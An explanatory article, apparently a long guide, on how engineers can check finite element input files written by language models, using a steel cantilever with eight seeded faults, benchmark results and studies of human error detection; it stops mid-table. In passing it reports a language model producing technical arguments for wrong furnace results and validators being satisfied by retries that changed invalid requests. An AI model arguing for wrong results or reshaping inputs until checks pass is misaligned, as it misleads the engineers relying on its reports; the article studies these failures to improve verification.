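# Checking finite element models written by a language model: hand calculations, known cases and convergence checks

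## What a language model writes when it sets up a simulation

The finite element method finds approximate numerical solutions to the equations of physics for bodies too irregular for an exact formula. Engineers use it to predict how far a girder bends, how hot a brake disc gets or at what frequency a turbine blade vibrates. A finite element model consists of the body, divided into small pieces called elements, together with its materials, supports and loads. A program called a solver uses the model to compute displacements, stresses or temperatures. Engineers give the solver the model either as an input file, which is text in the solver's own format, or through a script of commands that builds the same model. "Input file" here means either one.

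Language models now write solver input files from requests in ordinary English. Roylance (2001), in *Finite Element Analysis*, had already warned engineering students that mistakes in the input can give wildly wrong results that the analyst then overlooks. Finding such mistakes requires a rough understanding of what the solver does with the file.

### How the method works

Elements meet at nodes, the points where the solver computes its unknowns. In a stress analysis the unknowns at a node are its displacements in three directions; in a thermal analysis the unknown is the temperature. The teaching package DoITPoMS's *Finite Element Method* introduces the arithmetic with two springs in a row, and a model with a million nodes works in much the same way. Springs of stiffness k1 and k2 join nodes 1, 2 and 3. At each node the outside force f must balance the pull of the springs that meet there,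 which depends on the displacements u:

```
 k1·u1 − k1·u2                = f1
−k1·u1 + (k1 + k2)·u2 − k2·u3 = f2
        − k2·u2       + k2·u3 = f3
```

In matrix form this is Ku = f, where K is the stiffness matrix. The middle line shows how the solver assembles K for a larger body. Each element contributes a small matrix, and where two elements share a node, the solver adds their stiffnesses.

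The three equations have no unique solution yet, because nothing holds the chain in place. Sliding all three nodes by the same amount turns any solution into another one. If the engineer fixes node 1, gives both springs a stiffness of 100 N/mm and applies a 50 N pull to node 3, node 2 moves 0.5 mm and node 3 moves 1 mm. The first equation then gives a reaction of −50 N at the support. The engineer prescribes either a force or a displacement for each direction at each node, and the solver finds the other. A boundary condition is what the engineer prescribes on the edge of the model, such as a fixed displacement, a pressure or a heat flux.

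Nobody knows beforehand how the displacement varies inside a block of steel, so the finite element method assumes a simple pattern within each element and expresses it with shape functions. On a one-dimensional element running from x = 0 to x = 1, linear shape functions give u(x) = u0·(1 − x) + u1·x, a straight line between the displacements u0 and u1 at the two end nodes. A quadratic element has an extra node midway along each edge, so it can represent a curve. Two quadratic elements in a row have the same five nodes as four linear ones and usually come closer to the true solution, but they take more computation.

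The solver calculates stresses last, from the nodal displacements u. Strain measures how fast displacement changes from place to place, so the solver differentiates the shape functions to get a matrix B, with strain = Bu. The material's elastic constants form another matrix, D, and stress = DBu. (The element's stiffness matrix is the integral of BᵀDB over its volume.) The stresses in a coloured plot therefore depend on derivatives of approximate displacements, and are usually less accurate than the displacements from the same run.

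### A cantilever and its input file

The reference cantilever is a steel beam 500 mm long, held rigidly in a wall at one end, with a downward load of 1,000 N at the free end. Its cross-section is 20 mm wide and 50 mm deep, with the depth parallel to the load. Young's modulus E, the stiffness of the material, is 210,000 MPa. Poisson's ratio, which measures how much the steel thins when stretched, is 0.3. The yield stress, at which the steel starts to deform permanently, is 355 MPa. Bending moves the tip down by 0.95 mm, and the bending stress at the top and bottom of the root, where the beam meets the wall, is 60 MPa. The beam is useful as a reference because the correct answers are known.

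Two more facts turn the description into a specification, a written statement of the intended problem: the analysis is static and linear elastic, and the results needed are the tip deflection and the root stress. The units are N, mm and tonne. An input file for this problem might look like the one below. It is written for CalculiX, an open-source solver whose keyword format is largely the same as that of the commercial program Abaqus. The x axis runs along the beam from the wall, y across its width and z upwards. The model has ten brick-shaped elements in a row, and dots replace the long lists of numbers.

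```
*HEADING
Reference cantilever, units N, mm, tonne, s
*NODE
1, 0., 0., 0.
...
*ELEMENT, TYPE=C3D20R, ELSET=BEAM
...
*NSET, NSET=ROOT
...
*NSET, NSET=TIP
...
*MATERIAL, NAME=STEEL
*ELASTIC
210000., 0.3
*SOLID SECTION, ELSET=BEAM, MATERIAL=STEEL
*BOUNDARY
ROOT, 1, 3
*STEP
*STATIC
*CLOAD
TIP, 3, -125.
*NODE FILE
U
*EL FILE
S
*END STEP
```

Each part holds a decision that somebody, or something, has to make.

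| Part | Lines | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | *NODE, *ELEMENT | The shape and size of the body, and how finely to divide it |
| Element type | TYPE=C3D20R | Solid, shell or beam; linear or quadratic shape functions |
| Material | *ELASTIC | The material law and its constants |
| Section | *SOLID SECTION | Which elements have which material; for shells and beams also the thickness or profile |
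| Supports | *BOUNDARY | Which nodes cannot move, and in which directions |
| Loads | *CLOAD | Size, direction and place |
| Analysis step | *STEP, *STATIC | Static, vibration, buckling or heat flow; small or large displacements |
| Outputs | *NODE FILE, *EL FILE | Which results to keep |

The solver applies the force on the load line to every node in the set TIP, which contains the eight nodes of the last element's end face, so −125 gives 1,000 N in total. A file with −1000 on that line reads more naturally and runs without an error or warning, but it loads the beam with 8,000 N.

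The choice of units is also unstated. Abaqus' *Units* explains that the program has no built-in system and that the user must keep all the numbers consistent. With lengths in mm and forces in N, stresses come out in MPa and masses have to be in tonnes, so the density of steel is about 7.85 × 10⁻⁹ tonne/mm³. The file above has no density because a static analysis under a tip load doesn't use one. It also omits the yield stress, so the solver would report 600 MPa in this beam without a warning, and the engineer has to compare the result with the yield stress of 355 MPa.

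The Abaqus documentation lists geometry, materials and a type of analysis as required, and boundary conditions and loads as optional, since some analyses don't need them. The lines that define most of the intended problem can therefore be missing without breaking any rule of the format. A face with no entry is treated as free. If a static model has too few supports, the solver normally warns of a "numerical singularity" or a "zero pivot", according to Abaqus's introductory documentation. This is the same problem as with the unsupported springs. The solver gives no such warning when there are too many supports or they are in the wrong place.

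Real files are also much harder to read than this one. Input for Nastran, a solver whose format dates from punch cards, may come in any order, and its entries refer to one another by identification numbers. In *Back to Basics for CAE*, Favaloro, Kendall and colleagues had a language model explain such files rather than write them. They deleted the entries that say which bodies touch and how from a leaf-spring model, then asked what was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested in January 2025, listed completing the contact definition first. A separate program had helped it by following the cross-references and supplying the matching pages of documentation. The omission was also detectable from the file's structure, because the file defined contact bodies that nothing used, whereas a load of the wrong size would leave no such sign.

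### Where the language model sits

Developers have connected language models to solvers in several ways, which differ mainly in how many of the items in the table the model writes.

The simplest approach is to have the language model write the input files directly. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models for Geometry and Simulation File* (2025) tested nine language models on producing two files from one prompt, a geometry file for the mesh generator Gmsh and an input file for the open-source solver Elmer. In this setup, the language model is responsible for every row of the table and for making the two files agree, since the solver applies a load to whichever surface has the number given in its input file. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) had language models write scripts for the commercial program Ansys, while ordinary software controlled the runs and the number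 of retries. That software counted a task as completed once the run had produced at least one result image. Human raters scored quality separately, which was sensible because a simulation of a beam under eight times its intended load would also produce an image.

*FeaGPT* (2025) puts more conventional code between the description and the CalculiX file. The language model extracts parameters, and a program turns them into a mesh and an input file. Surfaces described as "fixed" become constraint sets, and the program picks the elements, using quadratic bricks where it can and linear tetrahedra where the geometry is complicated. Both rules are engineering decisions. In a drawing office, "fixed" may mean held in every direction or only kept from moving vertically. Linear tetrahedra are much too stiff in bending unless the mesh is very fine, so a complicated part gets the less accurate element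 even though no one asked for it.

Files for MOOSE, an open-source framework for coupled physics, also contain the equations, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*. MOOSE looks for the solution that makes a sum of terms equal zero. Each "Kernel" object in the file adds one term to that sum, such as heat conduction, heat storage or a heat source, and boundary objects add terms for the surfaces. The language model therefore decides which physics the run includes, both by the objects it writes and by those it leaves out. In a diffusion problem, a surface with no boundary object has zero flux, so a file that omits the cooling on one wall of a furnace describes a perfectly insulated wall. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) adds that the parameters in such a file depend closely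 on one another, so a change in one place has to carry through to others. The MOOSEnger assistant looks up documentation and examples, drafts the file, and calls tools to check and run it.

In a second arrangement, the language model calls the functions of a program that an engineer would otherwise operate with a mouse. In FEABench, a set of test problems, agents operate the commercial package COMSOL this way. They choose a ready-made physics interface, add features such as a fixed surface or a load, and set the properties of each. COMSOL supplies the interface's equations, so the language model doesn't have to write a weak form, but choosing the wrong interface or omitting a feature still changes the problem being solved.

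*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) drives Abaqus through its Python commands and includes an example of how many decisions a short request can leave to the language model. The request is for a model of a cube under uniaxial compression, with no other details. The language model immediately returns 193 lines. They specify a steel cube 10 mm wide with a modulus of 200,000 MPa, a mesh size of 1 mm, a top face that moves down by 0.5 mm, and a bottom face that cannot move in any direction. Some of these choices are inconsistent. Moving the top by 0.5 mm gives a strain of 5 per cent, which at that modulus means an elastic stress of about 10,000 MPa, some 28 times the yield stress of the steel in the reference cantilever. The fully fixed base also stops the cube from widening at the bottom, so the compression is not uniaxial there.

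Lei and colleagues added a step before the modelling in which the language model must check the request against a list and ask for anything missing. For the same cube, the language model then asked about size, material, load, units, gravity and the results wanted. It also asked whether the base should be free to expand sideways. The engineer approves the specification and a modelling plan before the language model writes any Abaqus commands. There are still as many decisions to make, but a person can see the important ones, which seems to me more useful than reducing their number.

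Language models can also write the solver code itself. In FEniCS, an open-source library, the user types the weak form, a version of the governing equations that balances work over the whole body. For the reference cantilever the central lines would be these, with the tip load entered as a traction t of 1 MPa on the 1,000 mm² end face:

```
a = inner(sigma(u), eps(v))*dx
L = dot(t, v)*ds(2)
```

The first line defines the stiffness and the second the load, and `ds(2)` restricts the load to surface number 2. Without the `(2)`, the line is still valid code, but the traction acts on every face of the beam and adds up to 72,000 N. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models program the finite element computations themselves, where the element formulations, material behaviour, boundary conditions and solution algorithm must all be consistent. A mistake can then be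 in the mathematics as well as in the data.

In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026) do not let the language model write the equations. Instead, it fills in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary code uses the form to select one of five templates that people wrote and tested: linear elasticity, rubber-like elasticity, plasticity, thermal stress and fracture. A validator rejects impossible constants and supports that leave the body free to move as a whole, then returns the error to the language model, which has up to three attempts to correct it. The language model writes code only for shapes outside a standard catalogue, and that code goes to Gmsh.

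The language model produced a valid form at the first attempt for 9 of 15 test requests, and for all 15 after retries. For the ten requests with labelled answers, it always chose the right template and filled in 97.1 per cent of the fields correctly. However, three of the 15 requests were invalid on purpose, and the retries turned these into forms that the validator accepted. An accepted form describes a physically possible problem, but not necessarily the one the user had in mind. The system did reject a very sparse request for an L-shaped bracket. In the geometry test, nine of ten unusual shapes passed, and a slot with rounded ends failed three times. The checks tested only for a positive volume, a working mesh and surfaces with the right names, so a hole with the wrong radius would pass.

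The template design prevents wrong equations, but every new kind of physics needs a new template. The language model still chooses the template, the dimensions, the material constants, the supports, and the position and size of each load. These are most of the decisions in the table, and all four arrangements leave them to the model.

### Three questions about a result

A wrong number from a simulation can have quite different origins, and the remedies have little in common.

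A setup fault is any difference between the problem in the file and the one the engineer intended, such as the 8,000 N load or the insulated furnace wall. Engineers have long had procedures for checking simulations, but as Song and colleagues point out, these rely on the assumption that the input file contains the equations its author meant. That assumption is weak when a language model writes the file. Three language models wrote MOOSE files, and between 41 and 60 per cent of those that ran departed from the expert's version of the requested problem. Setup faults are the main subject here.

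Verification checks whether the solver solves the stated equations accurately. Even a faultless input file gives an approximate answer, because elements have a finite size. The difference between the computed answer and the exact solution of the same equations is the discretisation error, which can be large. Upadhyay and Reinhart ran their own two-dimensional cantilever, for which beam theory predicts a tip deflection of 19.20 mm. With 86 elements they got 13.3 mm, almost a third too low, and with about 95,000 they got 19.21 mm. Using smaller elements reduces the discretisation error but doesn't correct a setup fault. If the file had doubled the load by mistake, the same refinement would still have converged, but to about 38.4 mm.

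Validation means checking against measurements whether the equations describe the real object well enough. A real wall gives a little under load, so a real beam with the dimensions of the reference cantilever would sink somewhat more than 0.95 mm, no matter how good the file and the mesh are.

The wall also shows why the specification must be written down before anyone judges the input file. Suppose the measured deflection is 1.1 mm and the file has a rigid support. If the engineer specified a rigid wall, the file is right and the idealisation is too crude. If the engineer specified a flexible wall, the same file contains a setup fault made by the language model.

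## Why a plausible result says little

An engineer usually sees the results of a finished simulation as a deformed shape, a coloured stress plot and a few numbers. A part with a known answer makes it easiest to see how much these depend on a correct input file. The table lists eight deliberate faults in the reference cantilever, labelled F1 to F8, and the static results for each.

| Fault | What is wrong | Tip deflection (mm) | Root stress (MPa) |
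|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.95 | 60 |
| F1 | Section turned on its side, 50 mm wide and 20 mm deep | 5.95 | 150 |
| F2 | Modulus of aluminium, 70,000 MPa | 2.86 | 60 |
| F3 | Full 1,000 N on each of five end nodes | 4.76 | 300 |
| F4 | Load spread along the length | 0.36 | 30 |
| F5 | Load acts sideways | 5.95 | 150 |
| F6 | One layer of fully integrated linear elements | about 0.64 | about 42 |
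| F7 | Density 1,000 times too high | 0.95 | 60 |
| F8 | Specified load of 10,000 N misread as 1,000 N | 0.95 | 60 |

Simple beam theory gives all of these values except those for F6. Turning the section on its side makes the beam 6.25 times more flexible, because bending stiffness grows with the cube of the depth but only in proportion to the width. A sideways load bends the beam in the same weak direction, so F1 and F5 give the same values. Spreading the load along the length halves its average distance from the wall, which halves the stress at the root.

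F6 differs from the others because the problem is set up correctly in the input file, which makes it a discretisation error by the definitions above, not a setup fault. The only change in the file is the element type, from C3D20R to C3D8, a brick with eight corner nodes and straight edges. Ten of these in a row cannot match the curve of a bent beam. They distort in shear instead, which takes extra force, so the tip moves about a third less than it should.

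F7 is a typical slip with units: 7.85 × 10⁻⁶ is the density of steel in kg/mm³ instead of tonne/mm³. The static results don't depend on it, so nothing changes until somebody reuses the file for a vibration analysis. The first vertical bending frequency then comes out at about 5.3 Hz instead of 167 Hz. (The beam also has a lower, sideways frequency, 67 Hz in the correct model.)

With F8, the file is identical to the correct one and is wrong only because it does not match the specification. The model gives a stress of 60 MPa, well below the 355 MPa at which the part starts to yield. The real part would yield, since its stress would reach 600 MPa if it stayed elastic.

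All nine models, including the correct one, show a smoothly bent beam with the highest stress at the wall and every stress below yield. Nothing in them would trigger a solver warning. Plotting programs normally magnify displacements until they are visible, so deflections of 0.36 mm and 5.95 mm can look the same. The shape of the curve hardly helps either, because when the tip deflections are scaled to match, the shapes under a spread load and a tip load differ by at most about 4 per cent of the tip deflection. Comparing the stress with the yield stress reveals an error only by luck. A model with five overloaded nodes gives 300 MPa and passes, whereas the earlier example with eight would give 480 MPa and fail.

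### Errors that leave no trace

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts language models' mistakes into benign, loud and silent ones. Its simulations track individual atoms in small time steps. Running one at 3,000 K instead of the requested 300 K is a loud error, because the results are obviously absurd. Using a time step of 1 femtosecond instead of 2 is a benign error. Using 3 femtoseconds is a silent one, because the run finishes but the thermodynamics is wrong. According to the paper, silent errors leave no signal in the output, and only inspecting the script can reveal them.

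For the cantilever, this is too pessimistic about F1 to F6, because they change the output and anyone who knows roughly what the deflection should be can notice. It is too optimistic about F8, because a reader inspecting the script would find nothing odd without the specification beside it.

The problem is older than language models. Kannan (2023), in *A clustering tool for interrogating finite element models*, described a program that the engineering firm Arup uses to locate errors in structural models. One reason he gave for the program was that automated processes increasingly generate such models, with less human oversight of how the parts fit together. He wrote that silent errors are harder to detect and that their causes are even harder to find.

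*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) fully documents an example. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics or finite elements used two language models to build a MOOSE model of a furnace in which methane deposits graphene on copper foil. The gas heats from 300 K to 1,273 K on its way in, and its density falls about fourfold. The language models left the density out of the term for methane carried by the flow, an omission that is correct only when the density is constant. The run converged, and the methane fraction dropped to about 27 per cent of its inlet value. The error in the transport equation caused this drop, but the plot looked plausible because a hot surface that consumes methane would be expected to produce a similar drop.

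Chiang and He call this a false summit. In the same project they found a second kind of failure, in which a wrong number enters early and is carried into later stages. An inlet velocity of 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s remained through thirteen further prompts. The researcher could not rely on expert intuition, and one of the language models produced technical arguments for wrong results. The errors were found by checking against numerical criteria written down before each stage, for example that the methane fraction must stay constant when the surface reaction is off. The study covered one researcher and one furnace, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

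### How often generated files are wrong

The best measurement so far is MooseBench, the benchmark Song and colleagues used to find that many runnable MOOSE files solve the wrong problem. It has 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, each paired with an expert's input file. Almost half concern heat conduction, 28 concern linear elasticity, and the rest cover plasticity, flow through porous ground and the growth of material phases. A language model gets one attempt at each request, and a program then compares the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions in its file with those in the expert's.

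| Language model | Files that ran, of 220 | Departed from the reference | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The percentages are shares of the files that ran. In the remaining cases the program could not decide. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra were tested in a later round, in which each model wrote a specification before implementing it. GPT-5.4 was tested in both rounds and did about equally badly, with 59 and 57 per cent, so writing the specification first made little difference. The error rates of the two newest models in the table differ by more than a factor of two, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its error rate. Even GPT-6.1 Terra produced a file that ran and passed every check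 for only about a third of the requests.

Of the 180 faulty files from the first three models, 173 had an error in the physics, most often in a coefficient (104 files) or a boundary condition (83 files). The cantilever's F2 is a coefficient error, and F3 to F5 are errors in the loading, which is a boundary condition.

A file that differs from the reference could still give the same answer, so Song and colleagues also solved the files that the first three models wrote for 98 of the requests. Many runs failed or covered a different region or time span. Of the 63 files that differed from the reference and could be compared with it, 56 gave a solution more than 1 per cent off. The median error was 1.93 times the size of the reference solution, nearly twice the error of a solution that is zero everywhere. Of the 48 files that passed every check, only 6 gave a solution more than 1 per cent off.

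One of the faulty files with a correct answer set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, but the concentration in that problem was uniform, so the diffusivity didn't affect the result. Similarly, in F7 a wrong density has no effect until an analysis uses it. Two of the files that passed every check had errors of about 100 per cent because the concentration changed within a layer 0.3 mm thick and the elements were between 1 and 5 mm long. As in F6, the files had no faults but the discretisation error was very large.

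Several features of the test limit what the percentages mean. Each model was called once and could not run the file, read an error message or look up documentation. GPT-5.4 in the first round and the commercial models in the later round ran with reasoning switched off. The comparison is literal, so a file in different units or with a mirrored geometry counts as wrong even if it is equivalent. The expert files can also contain errors; a revision corrected the sign of 38 terms in 34 of them. An engineer using a current model with reasoning, documentation and a solver should expect a lower error rate than the table suggests, but it is hard to say how much lower because most tests of such systems don't check the physics.

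### Agents that can run the solver

An agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools, for example to read files, run the solver and correct its work after an error. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested four general-purpose coding agents on simulation tasks. ("CAE" stands for computer-aided engineering, and a harness is the program around the language model.) On all six sets of problems, the best general agent matched or beat the published score of an agent built specially for simulation.

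| Benchmark | Problems | Best general agent | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench | 110 | 96.4% | Computed fields close to a reference solution |
| FEABench | 15 | 33.3% | One target value within 10% |
| MetaOpenFOAM v1 | 8 | 100% | The run converges |
| MetaOpenFOAM v2 | 13 | 100% | The run converges |
| NL2FOAM | 21 | 100% | The run converges |
| MCP-SIM | 12 | 100% | The run converges |

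The last column matters more than the scores, because the best agent solved every problem on the benchmarks that test only for convergence, and all eight faulty cantilevers would also pass that test. On FoamBench, Shi and Zhang found that scores based on execution differed by roughly 20 percentage points from scores based on a numerical comparison of the fields.

The FoamBench result is still impressive, and it is the best evidence that tools help. In Shi and Zhang's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, working in the Claude Code harness, got 106 of 110 fluid-flow problems (96.4 per cent) numerically right when it could make up to ten calls to the simulation tools and had to read the relevant tutorial first. It scored 71.8 per cent when limited to two calls, typically one to make the mesh and one to solve. It scored 92.7 per cent when reading the tutorials was optional and 80.9 per cent without them.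 Telling it to reflect on its own files before running them made no difference.

There are two reasons not to apply the 96.4 per cent to a stress analysis. The first is that FoamBench's problems are adapted from the official tutorials of OpenFOAM, an open-source program for fluid flow, so the agent had very similar solved examples to work from. There is usually no such example for an engineer's bracket. The second is that OpenFOAM isn't a finite element program. Of the finite element benchmarks in the comparison, only FEABench checks a number, and the best agents solved 5 of 15 problems on it. Shi and Zhang ran each configuration once and warn that a difference of one or two problems on such a small set is noise.

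Reports of the original FEABench results disagree. Shi and Zhang give the original specialised agent's published score as 5 of 15 too. But *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that its COMSOL agent produced a valid target value for only 2 of the 15 problems, and that only one of these was within 10 per cent of the correct answer. A different agent, which wrote Python code, got 4 within 10 per cent. The COMSOL agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

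The one COMSOL answer within 10 per cent, however, was 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature. The correct temperature was 18.3 °C, and the model had not solved the problem. An engineer would probably have accepted the answer, since 20 °C is an ordinary temperature for an object. The percentage error also depends on the temperature scale, at 9 per cent in degrees Celsius and 0.6 per cent in kelvins.

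More recent results for finite elements are better. Lei and colleagues tested their Abaqus agent on six benchmark problems, three times each, and it passed 16 of the 18 runs. The agent checks the model after every step, for instance by reading back the element type or looking at a picture of the loads. A second language model answered the agent's questions in place of an engineer. Eighteen runs on six problems are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that a careful system's error rate is well below MooseBench's figures.

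### Plausibility as evidence

A plausible result is some evidence for a correct model, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. The odds that a model is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Observing a feature of the result changes the odds like this:

```
odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(feature, if the model is right)
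                   ─────────────────────────────────
                   P(feature, if the model is wrong)
```

Suppose that half of all generated cantilever models are right. The correct model and all eight faulty ones show a smoothly bent beam with stresses below yield. The likelihood ratio for this result is therefore 1, and seeing it leaves the probability that the model is right at 50 per cent. If a quarter of the faulty models looked absurd, the ratio would be 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the probability that a normal-looking model is right would rise to 57 per cent.

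MooseBench allows a rough estimate of the ratio for another popular feature, a run that finishes. Between 41 and 60 per cent of the files that ran departed from the reference, compared with between 39 and 56 per cent of those that ran to completion. Completion therefore has a ratio only slightly above 1. The ratio should be even closer to 1 with an agent that keeps editing its file until the solver reports no errors, because nearly every file that reaches the engineer will have completed, whether it is right or wrong.

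Agreement with a reference solution is much stronger evidence. In the numerical comparison, 42 of the 48 files that passed every check agreed with the reference to within 1 per cent, as did 7 of the 63 faulty files. The likelihood ratio is (42/48)/(7/63), or about 7.9. If a file has a 50 per cent probability of being sound before the comparison, agreement raises that to about 89 per cent and disagreement lowers it to about 12 per cent.

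The probability that a file is correct still depends on how often the language model writes correct files. For GPT-6 Sol, 37 files passed every check and 97 differed from the reference. If that ratio holds for its files in general, agreement within 1 per cent raises the probability that a file is correct from 28 to 75 per cent. For GPT-6.1 Terra, 75 files passed and 40 differed, so the probability rises from 65 to 94 per cent. Agreement within 1 per cent can therefore be enough to accept a file from GPT-6.1 Terra, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that a file from GPT-6 Sol is wrong.

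The reference in this calculation was the solution of an expert's input file for the same problem. An engineer who had that solution would not need the generated file. In ordinary work the full reference is missing, so the engineer has to look for other features that correct models have and faulty ones usually lack.

### What experienced people notice

A competent analyst would check more than whether the stress is smooth and below yield, and might well notice that the cantilever is lying flat (F1) or bending sideways (F5). Someone who knows that the stress halves by the middle of the beam under a tip load, but falls to a quarter under a spread load, can recognise F4 from the stress plot. A stress of 300 MPa is also suspiciously high for a steel bar of this size carrying the weight of a 100 kg man. But the stress plot for F2 is identical to the correct one, as is every static result for F7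 and F8.

There is little direct evidence of how well people judge whether a result is reasonable. Hanson and Brophy (2009), in *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results*, gave civil engineering students a computer model that another engineer had made and asked whether its results were reasonable. In the 2004 class, 8 of 15 judged correctly. In 2007, after the course had added training in checking results, 10 of 14 did. Of those who judged correctly, only 1 in 2004 and 3 in 2007 found the source of the error. The samples are tiny, but detection rates of 53 and 71 per cent are not much protection.

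Practising engineers did better in another part of the same study. Eight of them took an exam in which each question had one reasonable answer and three unreasonable ones, with about five minutes per question. They picked the reasonable answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for students without the training and 66 to 69 per cent for those with it. This is the best support for the analyst's objection, but the exam was easier than reviewing a simulation. The engineers could always compare the right answer with the wrong ones. In one published question, the wrong options were also physically impossible, such as a beam that had moved at a fixed support, whereas none of the eight faults produces an impossible shape.

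People can compare pictures well without special knowledge, but they need a reference to compare them with. In *Spot the Difference* (2019), 567 people recruited online looked at pairs of simulation results and chose the one closer to a reference shown beside them. Their answers were very consistent, with correlations above 0.95 between recruitment platforms.

From interviews with practitioners, Hanson and Brophy collected 106 examples of how structural engineers had found errors. In 34, the engineer compared two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result, and in 25 the engineer recognised something from earlier projects. Only 4 errors were found because a result was ridiculously large or small. Another 14 were found during or after construction. The examples include only errors that somebody found, so they don't show how many went unnoticed. Hanson (2020), in *How Structural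 Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, drew on interviews with 35 engineers and concluded that training in quality control should rely heavily on comparison.

In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), students who inspected spreadsheets without help found 54 of 97 errors. They caught 69 per cent of the slips in carrying out a correct plan but only 48 per cent of the errors in the plan itself. Many setup faults in finite element models are also errors in the plan. For instance, a load spread along the beam can correctly implement a misread request.

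*Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. At Duke University, 38 engineering students judged four answers that GPT-5.1 had given to basic questions in mechanics and electromagnetism. They rejected the two wrong answers about 92 per cent of the time and the two correct ones 21 per cent of the time. They were therefore about 10 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, a higher likelihood ratio than that for agreement with the reference solution in MooseBench. But these were textbook questions that the students could work out themselves before deciding, and nobody can do that for a stress field with a million unknowns. Students who used AI tools more frequently did somewhat worse, although with 38 people and four questions this is a weak finding.

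Engineers could regain part of this advantage by working out at least some of a simulation's result in advance, but Hanson and Brophy's interviews suggest that people tend not to. All the students used numbers, such as an equilibrium check or an approximate solution, to review a hand calculation, but fewer than half did so for a computer result. Most judged the computer result by features such as the deflected shape. The training didn't raise the share who used numbers, which was 44 per cent in 2004 and 33 per cent in 2007.

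Engineers can trust a plausible model over evidence from the real structure. The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed in January 1978 after a snowstorm. HPAC's *The Computer in Engineering* attributes the collapse to an oversimplified computer model. The roof had already sagged during construction, but the engineers ignored the sagging because they believed the model.

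## Comparing the input file with the intended problem

An engineer can look for setup faults by comparing the input file with the specification line by line. This doesn't require a solver run, and it can find faults like F7, the wrong density, that leave the static results unchanged.

Automatic checks on input files often test something easier than whether the file describes the intended problem. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent that simulates the underground storage of carbon dioxide. The agent checks whether a file has the structure the simulator accepts, whether the values are physically possible, and whether the setup matches the request. A believable permeability in the wrong region passes the first two checks, so only the third can catch it. The same is true of the eight faulty cantilever files, which all have correct syntax and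 possible values. In the carbon dioxide study, all 20 of the language model's files had a valid structure when it had documentation and examples, compared with 5 of 20 without them. But all 20 passed the full set of acceptance checks only when rule-based code prepared the entire input.

### Writing the specification first

The engineer should write the specification from the drawing and the written requirements, preferably before opening the language model's file. The language model's summary of the task is a poor substitute, because if the language model misread the request, the summary and the file will probably contain the same error. It helps to note the source of each value, such as a drawing number, a clause in the requirements or the engineer's own assumption.

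A drawing of the reference cantilever would show the dimensions, the material and an arrow marked 1,000 N, but not whether the beam's own weight counts or whether the wall also stops the steel from thinning at the root. The engineer has to decide both, and should leave blank any line of the specification that is still undecided. Song and colleagues likewise told language models extracting a specification from a request to leave missing values blank and list them as missing.

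Yarmohamadi (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, built a beam-analysis assistant around such a list. It needs eight values before it can run an analysis, and it uses defaults only if the engineer asks for them. When a test request gave a length of 4000 and a load of 15000 without units, the assistant prompted for the units instead of filling them in.

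### Marking each item

The MOOSE verifier by Song and colleagues marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and an engineer checking by hand can use the same marks. An item is satisfied if the file matches the specification and violated if the two differ. It is unresolved if either value is missing or unreadable, for example when the load comes from a table in another file.

An unresolved item should not count as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 145 MOOSE files that ran. Of these, 59 passed every check, and 27 had no violations but some unresolved items. Counting those 27 as passes would have raised the total to 86 without any new evidence about them.

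The engineer has to go through the specification to find what is missing from the file, and through the file to find what the language model added. The agent by Taverniers and colleagues logs every default that its rule-based code fills in, with the value and the reason. The log doesn't include values that the language model chose, because nothing in the file marks them as the model's own. The engineer has to find these by looking for values in the file that aren't in the specification.

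Suppose a language model returns the file below for the reference cantilever. The mesh has two elements across the width and two over the depth. TIP contains the five nodes down the middle of the end face. The engineer plans to reuse the model for a vibration analysis, so the specification also gives the steel's density, 7,850 kg/m³.

```
*ELEMENT, TYPE=C3D20R, ELSET=BEAM
...
*INCLUDE, INPUT=root.nam
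*NSET, NSET=TIP
401, 402, 403, 404, 405
*MATERIAL, NAME=STEEL
*ELASTIC
210000., 0.3
*DENSITY
7.85E-6
*SOLID SECTION, ELSET=BEAM, MATERIAL=STEEL
*BOUNDARY
ROOT, 1, 3
*STEP
*STATIC
*CLOAD
TIP, 3, -1000.
*END STEP
```

| Item | Specification | File | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | One consistent set | Modulus in N/mm², density in kg/mm³ | Violated |
| Geometry | 500 mm in x, 20 mm in y, 50 mm in z | Node coordinates span 500, 20 and 50 | Satisfied |
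| Elastic constants | 210,000 MPa and 0.3 everywhere | 210000. and 0.3 for all elements | Satisfied |
| Density | 7,850 kg/m³ | 7.85E-6 | Violated |
| Element type | Quadratic solid | C3D20R | Satisfied |
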